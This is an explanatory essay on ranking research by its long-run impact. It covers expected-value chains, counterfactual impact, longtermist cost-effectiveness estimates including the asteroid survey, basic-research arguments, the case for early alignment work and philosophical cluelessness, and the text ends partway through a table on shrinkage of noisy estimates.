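# Choosing research by its long-run impact: why forecasts of what will matter most are contested

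## What does it mean to rank research by its long-run impact?

Research prioritisation means deciding which research to do or fund when there is not enough time or money for all of it. Funding panels commonly consider the quality of the proposal and the applicant's record, and some also ask what use the result will have within a few years. A more demanding standard is long-run impact, which is the difference a piece of research makes years or decades later, compared with what would have happened without it. Its advocates mostly apply it to research directions, which are lines of work that span several projects, such as vaccine design.

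Suppose a virologist has two offers of funding. One pays for two years of work on a flu vaccine that keeps without refrigeration. The project will probably succeed, and some clinics in hot countries will probably use the vaccine. The other offer pays for ten years of work on a general method for designing vaccines against whole families of viruses, including viruses not yet discovered. That work might start a new field if it succeeds, but it will probably fail.

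Calling the ten-year project the better choice in the long run is a forecast that depends on at least five conditions, any of which can fail even if the others hold. The work has to succeed, and the team has to finish before the need has passed. Someone has to use the result, and its use has to do good on balance. The result also has to be something that nobody else would have produced soon anyway.

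### The chain as a formula

Expected impact is the product of these links, added up over the different ways the world might go:

Expected impact = sum over scenarios of P × S × T × U × C × V

Here *P* is the probability of a scenario, such as an early or a late pandemic. *S* is the chance that the work succeeds in that scenario, *T* is the chance that it is ready in time if it succeeds, and *U* is the chance that someone uses it if it is ready. *C* is the counterfactual share, the part of the benefit that would have come later or not at all without the work. *V* is the net value of the use, which is negative if the result does more harm than good. The figures below are invented and scaled so that the two-year project is worth 1.

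| Link | Two-year project | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds (S) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ready in time (T) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Someone uses it (U) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual share (C) | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Net value (V) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Product | 1 | 10 |

The ten-year project wins by ten to one, although it has only a 2.5% chance of ever getting as far as use.

The table contains a mistake, though, because it averages each link over the scenarios before multiplying. Suppose the next pandemic is equally likely to come in five years or in twenty, and the design method would be worth 1,500 units in the early case, because that pandemic would be worse, and 500 in the late one. The average is 1,000, as in the table. But a ten-year project can be ready only for the late pandemic, when the method is worth 500, so its expected impact drops from 10 to 5. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) give the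 same warning about a related formula in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. They break long-run value into how much an effect is worth per unit of time, how long it lasts, and how far its duration depends on the event in question, and they point out that multiplying the averages of these factors does not in general give the average of their product.

Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers have counted how often research moves from one stage to the next. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) followed 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years earlier. Of these, 50% had reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% regulatory approval. Because these are shares of all 281 therapies, the success rates for the later steps are higher: 80% of the therapies that reached a human study went on to a randomised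 trial, and about 12% of those were approved. Approval rates also varied widely by disease. Regulators approved 20% of the cancer therapies, though there were only 15 of them, and 1% of the 166 therapies for circulatory diseases.

A stricter definition of use lowers the figure again. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, describes what became of 101 articles that appeared in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983 and clearly promised a major clinical application. By 2003 researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in a published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one positive result. Five were in licensed use when Ioannidis wrote, and one was in wide use. Translation is also slow. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years from basic discovery to the first highly cited human study, among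 discoveries that were translated.

People tend to be too optimistic about chains like these. In a 1974 passage that the website Farnam Street reprints, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, in which people start from the chance of success at a single stage and adjust too little for the number of stages. Five links at 80% each leave a 33% chance overall, which is lower than most people would guess. Multiplying stage by stage can also give a figure that is much too low, if the forecaster slightly underestimates every link or lists only one of several routes to success.

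### Having an answer sooner

The counterfactual share is perhaps the easiest link to forget. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for considering it in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). The chapter opens with a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, proves the winner was capable of something important and didn't do it. Bostrom argues that a discovery moves information from a later date to an earlier one, so its value is the value of having the information sooner. *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes this argument at length. If another team would have solved the problem next year, the discoverer has given the world one year's use of the answer, and Bostrom would weigh that against what the same person could have produced on another problem. A small head start can still be worth a great deal when people use the answer at once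 or when urgent further work depends on it.

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, estimates the value of an extra dollar of research. Research that one funder skips usually gets done later by someone else, so the extra dollar brings the solution forward slightly. In his example, the world spends $5 billion a year on nuclear fusion, and a working reactor would be worth $1,000 billion a year. One more dollar in the year of success would bring the reactor forward by a five-billionth of a year, which is worth $200. Cotton-Barratt then assumes a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. This lowers the value to about $22, because success may never come and because a dollar will be a smaller share of a bigger field when it does. He thinks his simplifying assumptions, such as that other funders do not react,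 add an error of perhaps a factor of two or three. The formula gives a higher value to work on neglected problems, meaning those that already receive little effort. If the world spent half as much on fusion, the extra dollar would be worth twice as much.

Estimates differ on how often someone else would have done the same work anyway. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Lemley cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies and concludes that two or more independent teams arrived at almost all of them at about the same time. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Clancy looked at evidence on ordinary papers and found a rate of only 2–3%. If a rival's chance of publishing the same idea stays at that level every year, an idea its author drops has a 54–67% chance of remaining unpublished for twenty years. The two findings are compatible because Lemley's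 surveys cover famous inventions, and important problems attract more researchers. With a 10% yearly chance, which Clancy offers as an illustration for important ideas, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12%.

This makes it hard to rank research by impact. When everyone can see that a problem matters, *V* is high and *C* is low. On Clancy's reading, the large counterfactual gains come from ideas whose importance shows only in retrospect, and forecasters will miss those ideas. Scientific credit doesn't track the counterfactual share either. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that structural biology teams that lost a race to publish received 21% fewer citations than they would otherwise have had, so they kept most of the credit for a result another team had already published.

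Haggstrom, a mathematician, largely accepts Bostrom's view but notes an oddity in it. Two groups announced proofs of the same statement, Parisi's conjecture, on the same day. Suppose the proof would have taken another ten years if neither group had worked on it. Judged one at a time, neither group made any difference, because the other had the proof anyway, but together they saved ten years. Counterfactual impacts therefore need not add up to the total. The puzzle mostly goes away for a funder deciding whether to back both groups, because the relevant comparison is between backing both and backing neither.

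A commenter under the same post pointed out that nobody knows when a result will be needed, which may be the more practical difficulty. Google's early search engine relied on a theorem about matrices that was then roughly a century old. The commenter argued that proving it fifty years later would have made no difference, but that a delay of two hundred years would have mattered.

### How errors compound

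Nobody knows any of these links precisely. Suppose the virologist knows each of the five to within a factor of 3 (one standard deviation), so that about two times in three the truth lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the uncertainty in the product is 3 to the power √5, or a factor of about 12. The ten-year project's score of 10 then has a range from a little under 1 to almost 120, and the truth falls outside that range about one time in three. If the two-year project's score is equally uncertain, an estimated lead of ten to one still leaves roughly one chance in four that the two-year project is the better choice.

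This simplification overstates the uncertainty in some ways and understates it in others. A probability of 0.5 cannot be three times too low, so links close to 1 have less room for error, and the two-year project's score is less uncertain than the other's. But assuming that the errors are independent understates the uncertainty, because an enthusiast tends to overrate every link together, and five errors of a factor of 3 in the same direction multiply to 243. Errors that affect both projects equally don't change the ranking.

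Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show that multiplying single best guesses can hide a substantial chance that the result is zero. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the share of planets with life, and published answers range from 0.0003 to 100 million. In a toy version, nine factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If all nine are set to the midpoint, 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold 100 civilisations and has practically no chance of being empty. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100, but most of it comes from a minority of crowded galaxies. Similarly, the expected impact of a ten-year project can come mostly from a few lucky combinations in which every factor turns out favourable.

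### Three disputes that get run together

Arguments about long-run research priorities often go wrong because the parties disagree about different things. One dispute, which affects only *V*, is the moral question of whether benefits to people in the distant future count as much as benefits today. Longtermism, the view that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future, depends on those future benefits counting for a good deal.

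Whether anyone can predict such effects is a separate question. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines the objection that distant effects may be so nearly unpredictable that an action's expected value depends mainly on near-term considerations, however large the future is. Someone can raise this objection and still care about future people as much as any longtermist.

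Forecasts might also carry some information but not enough to rank one research direction above another. This problem arises even for someone who cares only about people now alive, since the virologist's ten-year project could produce benefits within their lifetimes. MacAskill and colleagues reply that rough estimates can be informative when the options differ by many orders of magnitude. The arithmetic above supports this, since the chance of having the order wrong falls to about 2% with a measured lead of a thousand to one. But a lead that large may itself result from a wild guess in one of the links, which is a reason for shrinkage, or pulling a noisy estimate back towards what one would have guessed beforehand.

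Ranking research is especially hard in AI safety because whether the work helps in time depends on a date nobody knows. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated milestone. A researcher who expects that milestone in five years has reason to rank slow, theoretical alignment work lower than one who expects it in thirty.

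Some people have still tried to rank the options. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to score research areas from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security. The experts rated areas from 1 to 5 on importance (how likely the work is to reduce harm significantly) and tractability (how much $10 million would achieve). These scores correspond roughly to *V* and *S*, but neither separately measures whether the work would be ready in time or whether someone else would have done it. The organisers also encouraged respondents to score only the areas they knew at first hand, so differences in scores between areas may partly reflect who scored them.

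## Why judge today's research by distant payoffs?

The virologist's funder could avoid most of these difficulties by ignoring anything more than a few years away. There are four well-known arguments against doing so, from moral philosophers, defenders of pure science, a mathematician giving career advice and researchers worried about advanced AI. The arguments don't all favour the same research.

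### The number of future lives

Longtermists start from the size of the future. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argues that humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years, so the expected value of the future is astronomically large. He adds that some of the things people could do now would shape that future by an amount that isn't ridiculously small. He concludes that what matters most, from a global perspective, is to do whatever is best for the path our descendants will follow over all that time. Beckstead is considering only good and bad consequences, not other moral considerations.

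The claim about value assumes that a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it and that an extra good life makes the world better. Beckstead defends these moral assumptions at length. The reasoning also assumes risk neutrality, meaning that a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people is exactly as good as saving one person for certain.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) quantify the argument by comparing ways to spend $100. Their benchmark for near-term good is distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which saves a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They use three estimates of the number of future lives. The smallest, 100 trillion, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a mammal species, with 10 billion lives in each century. The middle estimate is a billion billion, and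 a one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the solar system is enough to produce it. Their main estimate, a trillion trillion, reflects the possibility of settling the galaxy and of conscious digital minds.

A vast future is no help if nobody can affect it predictably, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that the expected effects of many decisions fade with time. They look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, conditions that tend to last for a very long time once the world is in them. Extinction is the clearest example. Here is how many lives they think $100 saves on average:

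| Use of $100 | 100 trillion future lives | A billion billion | A trillion trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past asteroid survey | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Further asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Health systems, against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If the future holds 100 trillion lives, AI safety is the only use of new money that does more good than bednets, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence to go on. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The first figure is well below the median of 5% in a survey of AI researchers that they cite, but nobody has measured anything like the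 second. Still, the two guesses together would have to be 4,000 times too generous for bednets to do as much good. A funder who thinks an untested guess could be that far off will not be persuaded by the table.

Their estimates also assume that the field is neglected. The only major foundation they could name with AI risk as a key focus was spending less than $30 million a year. They aren't sure their view would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

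Their fallback argument is that if nothing available today does more good than bednets, society could fund research to find something that would, or save its money until a better option turns up. A critic therefore has to show both that nobody can do much for the far future now and that nobody is likely to find a way later.

### The asteroid survey

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks longtermism holds for far fewer decisions than its supporters believe, but he makes an exception for asteroids. Extinction is permanent and astronomers can predict orbits, so his reasons for expecting long-run effects to fade or cancel out hardly apply. In *The scope of longtermism*, he examines the Spaceguard Survey, a set of projects that the US Congress funded to track dangerous objects near Earth. The survey mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of $70 million.

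An asteroid that size hits Earth about once in 6,000 centuries. Thorstad supposes that an undetected one arriving this century would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and his lowest estimate of future lives is 10 trillion. His preprint puts the cost at about $7 per expected life. The inputs give a very different answer:

Expected lives at stake = 10 trillion × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,667

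Cost per life = $70 million ÷ 1,667 ≈ $42,000

Leaving out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact gives the printed figure of $7. Thorstad's 2021 working paper has the same figure, so the error went uncorrected through at least two years of revision. Even $42,000 is optimistic, because it assumes that spotting the asteroid always prevents the extinction. Thorstad adds that with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of preparing successfully, the cost would still be $7,000, but the corrected figure is $42 million.

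At the lowest estimate, then, saving a life through the survey costs about ten times as much as through bednets. With 100 trillion future lives the cost falls to $4,200, which is about level with bednets, and with a billion billion it is 42 cents. Greaves and MacAskill get similar results from different assumptions. They count only asteroids more than 10 km across. These are much rarer, but they give them a 1% chance of causing extinction and assume that a warning would cut the risk by a twentieth. With 100 trillion future lives, the cost is then $2,000 per life.

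Even this depends on which spending figures one uses. In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) makes the same assumptions about asteroids but counts $600 million of spending to date, and gets $18,000. So Thorstad concedes more than his own lowest estimate supports. A longtermist can restore the point by assuming more future lives, but most of the extra lives come from scenarios in which people leave Earth or digital minds exist.

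There are also reasons to think 10 trillion is too high. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that a civilisation saved from one catastrophe can still fall to another. If the total risk of extinction stays at 1% a century, humanity can expect about a hundred more centuries. At 10 billion lives per century, that is a trillion lives, and the survey's cost rises to $420,000 per life. At a constant 20% a century, close to some longtermists' estimates for this century, the expected future is only four centuries and the cost passes $10 million per life. People who expect the risk to fall sharply after a dangerous period will estimate a much longer future and a much lower cost per life.

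The survey seems worth its cost even if we ignore everyone born after the next century. Newberry also calculates its value assuming that asteroids never cause extinction. An asteroid between 1 and 10 km across has about a 1-in-5,000 chance of hitting Earth in a given century, and the impact might kill 1.9 billion people. If a warning gave a one-in-twenty chance of preventing those deaths, the survey cost $31,600 per life saved on the $600 million figure, or about $3,700 on the $70 million one. Newberry notes that governments commonly value a life at around $9 million.

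Most big asteroids have now been mapped, so a funder today has to ask what additional money would achieve. Greaves and MacAskill find that further detection is more cost-effective than bednets on their middle estimate of the number of future lives, but not on their smallest. Newberry's estimate for the same work is much more favorable, at just under $1,800 per life even if humanity never leaves Earth. But it omits the 1% chance that an impact causes extinction and the 5% chance that a warning helps, both of which Newberry applied to the past survey. Including them raises the cost to about $3.6 million per life.

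This matters for a dispute about how much Thorstad conceded. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked on a forum whether any leading longtermist had properly answered him. A commenter called trammell replied that the asteroid case is enough to defeat Thorstad's paper, because anyone with a dollar to give could give it to asteroid monitoring. Others objected that longtermists mostly prefer AI work, whose effects are far harder to predict. One added that if AI is as dangerous as many longtermists think, the asteroid survey may have given us only a few decades of monitoring and no vast future. Trammell's reply works only if a dollar does more good in further monitoring than in bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, that requires a future almost a thousand times larger than 100 trillion lives.

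### Useful results that nobody was looking for

Defenders of basic research also appeal to distant payoffs, but they doubt that anyone can predict them. Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study, recalls a conversation with George Eastman in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). Eastman, the founder of Kodak, meant to spend his fortune on education in useful subjects. Flexner asked him who was the most useful worker in science, and Eastman named Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi was inevitable and that the real credit for radio belonged to James Clerk Maxwell, who had done abstruse calculations about electricity and magnetism in 1865. Marconi applied for his first patent in 1896, so anyone who had paid for Maxwell's work in the hope of a product would have waited three decades.

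This is an argument about funding only if many of the most valuable applications grow out of research that wasn't aimed at them, and if funders who insist on a use are likely to reject such research. The successes must also be large enough to make up for the failures. Flexner grants that doing away with the word "use" would free some harmless cranks and waste some money, in a passage quoted in Backreaction's *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (2012).

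Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's scientific research during the Second World War, turned the idea into policy. His 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier* described basic research as scientific capital that practical applications draw on. Bush warned that, under pressure for quick results, applied research drives out pure research unless someone deliberately protects it. He wanted the federal government to protect it, and Congress created the National Science Foundation five years later.

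Flexner's example is persuasive partly because he chose it with hindsight. It doesn't show how many other abstruse calculations of the 1860s led nowhere. He also considers whether Marconi's contribution was inevitable but doesn't consider this for Maxwell's, though another physicist might soon have found the same theory, much as the rival inventors Lemley describes arrived at the same technologies.

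Flexner's argument supports having a budget for basic research, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two projects within that budget. If anything, it counts against choosing by forecast impact, since Flexner thought that asking about use hindered research. Greaves and MacAskill's argument, by contrast, requires somebody to foresee that a particular piece of work will make extinction less likely. A funder can accept both arguments by dividing the money, but would have to choose the projects in each part by different rules.

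### Important problems with a way in

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs who invented an early family of error-correcting codes, thought scientists should choose their problems much more deliberately. In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, he described joining the chemists at lunch and asking them what the important problems in their field were. Later he asked which of those problems they were working on. He had to find other people to eat with after he asked why they were doing their present work if it wasn't important and wasn't likely to lead to anything important.

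Hamming reasoned that a minor problem can take as many years as a major one, and solving it brings much less. He also counted a problem as important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it, a condition that people who repeat his advice sometimes drop. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would all have been worth a fortune, but his colleagues at Bell Labs didn't work on them because nobody knew where to begin.

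In terms of the formula for expected impact, Hamming wanted both the value of the result and the chance of success to be high. This is stricter than multiplying the two, because in a product an enormous value can make up for a tiny chance. A rule like Hamming's protects researchers from choosing a project only because someone guessed that its value would be enormous. It can also rule out the founding work of a new field, when researchers must first find a way to approach the problem. Hamming never said how high the chance of success had to be, so it's hard to say whether he would have called the virologist's ten-year project, with its one-in-ten chance, a reasonable attack.

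In Richard Hamming's experience, the best scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea suggests a way to solve one of them. That suits a researcher who can change direction in a week better than a funder who has promised ten years of salaries. Hamming had also mostly studied scientists who succeeded, and some of the others must have chosen an important problem and a plausible approach but made no progress.

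### Starting before the need

The usual argument for doing alignment research early is that some problems take so long to solve that people have to start well before they need the answer. The best-known version is probably in a 2014 newspaper article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people probably wouldn't just reply that it should call when it got here, but that the world was treating AI in more or less that way.

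The argument assumes that some of the work has to happen in sequence, so extra money later can't make up for lost years. It also assumes that finishing late is much worse than finishing early. Suppose a safety method needs fifteen years of work, and the date when people will need it is equally likely to fall at any time between ten and forty years from now. A team that starts today has an 83% chance of finishing in time, compared with 50% for a team that starts in ten years. This reasoning doesn't depend on the far future, because the people who need the method could be alive already.

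Starting later does less harm if the work then goes faster. If better tools a decade from now would cut a fifteen-year project to five years, a team that waits for them will still finish in year fifteen, with a third of the effort. Researchers who start early can also aim at the wrong target, since nobody knows exactly what kind of system their method will have to control. And if the method is needed within ten years, a fifteen-year project will be too late even if it starts today. The case for starting slow work early is therefore strongest when the deadline leaves enough time to finish but little room for delay.

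### The case for putting present harms first

Many researchers in AI ethics think that harms people already suffer, such as unfair decisions by algorithms or the loss of privacy, deserve priority. Some of them hold that people owe more to those alive today than to those who may live later, or that the worst off should come first. Thorstad mentions a related view that duties to repair past wrongs take precedence over promoting welfare in the far future. A more practical argument is that researchers can measure existing harms, find out within a few years whether a remedy works, and change course if it doesn't, while work on a distant catastrophe may never get that kind of correction.

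People often describe this as a dispute between "near-term" and "long-term" research. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that these labels mix four separate questions:

- Capabilities: should research deal with today's AI systems or with much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: should it focus on immediate effects on society or on effects much further ahead?
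- Certainty: should it stay with well-understood problems or take on speculative ones?
- Extremity: should it consider harms of every size or concentrate on the very largest?

Each question has a range of answers, and answering one doesn't settle the others. A study of how current hiring software might entrench inequality for generations combines present capabilities with distant impacts. A study of whether a system already on sale might help a terrorist make a weapon also concerns current AI, but the possible disaster could happen next year, and the harm is extreme and uncertain. A funder who just asks for "near-term" work could end up with either project, or could reject both.

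The separation is less clear in practice. MichaelA (2020), in *[Link and commentary] Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubts that unfair algorithms or changing privacy norms will have effects lasting centuries, and suspects that Prunkl and Whittlestone mean decades when they write "long-term". That difference is decisive for a longtermist, because the enormous numbers in the argument come from thousands of centuries. MichaelA also questions whether concern for the worst off leads people away from work on catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks that early death is worse than unfair treatment, or that some catastrophes would leave many people in extreme suffering, could share that concern and still work on preventing catastrophe.

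Critics also say that talk of distant disasters draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with three online experiments on 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate social problems or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed supply of worry. It is much weaker evidence about research funding, because a fixed budget forces a choice and a few dozen officials and donors may matter more than public opinion.

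## Does uncertainty about the far future defeat the argument?

Some philosophers think that nobody can ever tell, even roughly, which of two projects would make the distant future better. Others think we sometimes can, as with the asteroid survey, but too rarely to guide most spending.

### Cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that ignorance of distant effects undermines consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. His argument starts with the fact that even trivial acts change who is born. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) gives the example of someone who stops to help an old woman across the road. The pause slightly delays other people on the street, which changes who meets whom that day. A couple who conceive even a few seconds later than they otherwise would will almost certainly have a different child. Everything that child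 does, good or bad, then depends partly on the decision to help.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain how this becomes an argument against consequentialism. The Holocaust changed who was born in later generations, so a consequentialist could hardly say whether Hitler did wrong in starting it. But he plainly did, so consequentialism must be false.

Greaves argues that we can't dismiss an act's distant effects by assuming that they fade or that the good and bad ones balance out. The number of people whose existence depends on the act grows from one generation to the next, and random effects rarely add up to zero. If an act has a million independent effects, each as likely to save a life as to end one, the net effect will be, on average, about 800 lives saved or lost.

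Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident about which of two acts will turn out better. But people can still choose by expected value. For every way that helping an old woman across the road could lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible way that walking past her could. These possibilities cancel exactly when we compare the expected values of the two acts, even though the actual effects won't, so only the benefit of getting her across the road remains. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and thinks it's harmless.

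Greaves's answer relies on some version of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejected that principle, and an unrestricted version leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about the next book someone takes from a shelf, the principle gives a probability of a half that it's red when the options are "red" and "not red", but a tenth when the options are ten colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because medical statistics depends on similar neutral starting assumptions. A forum reply that borrows Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that saving a life doesn't become less important because larger unknown effects are also at stake.

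Greaves worries more about complex cluelessness, which arises when there are real reasons to expect one option to have better distant effects, other real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets. Preventing a child's death changes the size of the population for decades, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population does good and that it does harm. Those effects could outweigh the benefit to the child, and they don't cancel out, because the arguments on each side aren't symmetrical.

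Research choices often have this form. The virologist's general method for designing vaccines might stop future pandemics, but the same knowledge might help someone design a virus that vaccines can't stop. Suppose the method is worth 1,000 units if nobody misuses it, and does 20,000 units of harm if somebody does. Its expected value is 790 if the chance of misuse is 1%, but minus 1,100 if the chance is 10%. If the funder's alternative is certain to be worth 100, the method has the higher expected value only if the chance of misuse is below about 4%, and there may not be enough evidence to tell whether it is.

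An orthodox Bayesian would tell the funder to settle on one probability and act on it. Greaves considers keeping the whole range instead. Under a lenient rule, an option is acceptable unless some alternative beats it at every probability in the range, so the funder may choose either project. Under a strict rule, an option is acceptable only if no alternative beats it at any of those probabilities, so neither project passes. Greaves thinks it is more promising to say that it's indeterminate whether either choice is acceptable, because this would explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable. She also notes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make those choices without being paralysed.

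Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of cluelessness is disputed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, thinks the distinction needs only a small repair. Helping the old woman makes some later events more likely, such as becoming her friend, so the possibilities aren't perfectly symmetrical. The case is harmless because there's no reason to expect those events to be substantially better or worse overall.

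Alan Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, raises a deeper difficulty for counterfactual impact by denying that there is always a fact about what would have happened otherwise. If you had gone to the pub instead of helping an old woman, someone might have tossed a coin there, but it isn't true that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. The same holds for every chance event that would have followed, including which children people would have conceived. This is a problem for anyone who claims to know exactly what difference a discovery made over all of history, but less of a problem for a funder comparing the probabilities of different outcomes, which is all the formula for expected impact requires.

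### Thorstad's three limits

Thorstad gives three reasons to think that the long-run effects of most available options are too small in expectation to outweigh the short-run ones. He doesn't claim that anyone is always clueless.

He calls the first one rapid diminution. An act might have an enormous effect on the distant future, but the probability of an effect may fall faster than its size grows. Suppose the possible effects of an act follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance that it saves more than fifty lives is then below one in a million, and astronomical benefits are so unlikely that they add practically nothing to the expected value. Under a different distribution, an effect ten times as large might be only five times less likely, and each tenfold increase in size would then add twice as much expected value as the one before.

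It matters how often large effects last, and Thorstad looks for evidence in persistence studies, a branch of economics that traces the long-term effects of historical events. Researchers studying the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam found that, half a century later, the most and least heavily bombed areas showed no statistically significant differences on measures such as population, poverty and consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Researchers have also reported lasting effects, such as lower social trust in the places that the African slave trade hit hardest. Thorstad replies that such findings are few, that many are controversial, and that most of the events did good or harm at the time comparable to their long-term effects.

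The bombing studies are weaker evidence about the far future than they appear. As the commenter trammell points out in the forum thread on Thorstad's criticisms, a city that regains its old population may still be ten years behind where it would have been, and may stay behind. Comparing heavily bombed areas with lightly bombed ones partly answers this objection, since a large permanent lag should show up as a difference between them. But that comparison can't detect an effect on the whole country, such as that of ending the war, because both kinds of area would be affected.

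Bombed cities could also draw people and money from places that the bombs had missed, but a worldwide disaster would leave no such places. In *Summary thread* (Tremlett, 2025), Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden describe their chapter of the book *Essays on Longtermism*, which examines three standard models of population. In all three, the population might not recover from a catastrophe that destroys people, physical capital and natural resources in equal proportion. These are only models, but they give some reason not to generalise from two countries to the world.

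Thorstad's next limit is washing out. Long-run effects may be large, but if they are about as likely to be bad as good, most of their expected value cancels. The Roman sack of Carthage, for example, helped to shape Western civilisation, but it's still hard to say whether that was for the best. Thorstad argues that someone with no evidence about an act's distant effects should start by assuming that good effects are as likely as equally large bad ones, and that weak evidence should change this view only slightly.

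He gives three reasons for thinking that forecasts of long-run value are usually weak evidence. First, people have tested few forecasts that look even twenty or thirty years ahead, with mixed results, and outside a few sciences he knows of no studies that test forecasts over centuries. Second, most professional forecasters decline to make such predictions, and risk analysts who advise on very long-term dangers increasingly list and manage the possibilities without giving them probabilities. Third, value depends on many things at once. It's fairly easy to predict how many malaria deaths a bednet programme will prevent, but much harder to predict its combined effect on population, economic growth and government services.

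Professionals' reluctance to make such forecasts is the least convincing of these reasons. Shakked Noy, an economics student at MIT, says in Tremlett's thread that academic economics rewards precise causal estimates from large datasets and leaves little room for speculative work on the long term. So economists may avoid century-long forecasts because journals wouldn't publish them, regardless of the forecasts' value. Thorstad acknowledges this possibility. His point about the many components of value is harder to answer, except where a single outcome such as extinction matters more than everything else.

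The possible good and bad effects also have to cancel out almost completely to support the sceptic's case. If an act has a 51% chance of saving a million lives and a 49% chance of causing a million deaths, it still saves 20,000 lives in expectation. Longtermists can accept that 98% of the value cancels out and still claim an enormous expected benefit. But they then have to justify the 51%, and with so little evidence a forecaster could easily have estimated 49%, which would make the act harmful in expectation.

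The last limit is option unawareness: people can choose only among the options they know about. Thorstad imagines that treating some group of seventeen children for blindness, on exactly the right days, might greatly improve the long-term future, but nobody could identify those children. In practice, a donor with $5,000 will choose among half a dozen charities, and probably none of them has such effects. A research funder choosing among applications is in much the same position. Some study might change the next thousand years, but perhaps nobody has thought of proposing it.

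### How much of an estimate to believe

Washing out has a simple mathematical form, which Thorstad takes from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Suppose a forecaster's estimate, or signal, equals the true value of a project plus random noise. Before seeing the estimate, the forecaster expects a value of zero, with some spread around it. If the noise and the spread of true values both follow normal distributions, the best estimate afterwards is:

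Posterior estimate = D × signal

D = 1 ÷ (1 + noise variance ÷ prior variance)

A variance is the square of a standard deviation. The prior variance measures how much the true values of such projects differ from one another, and the noise variance measures how far estimates tend to fall from those values. When the noise is small, D is close to 1 and the forecaster can accept the estimate with little adjustment. As the noise grows, D falls toward 0 and the forecaster learns less from the estimate.

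Now take a long-horizon project with an estimated value of 10 and a noise standard deviation of 3, and a short-horizon project with an estimated value of 4 and a noise standard deviation of 1. If the true values of both kinds of project have a standard deviation of 1, shrinkage reverses the ranking:

| | Long project | Short project |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 10 | 4 |
| Noise variance ÷ prior variance | 9 | 1 |
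| D | 0.1 | 0.5 |
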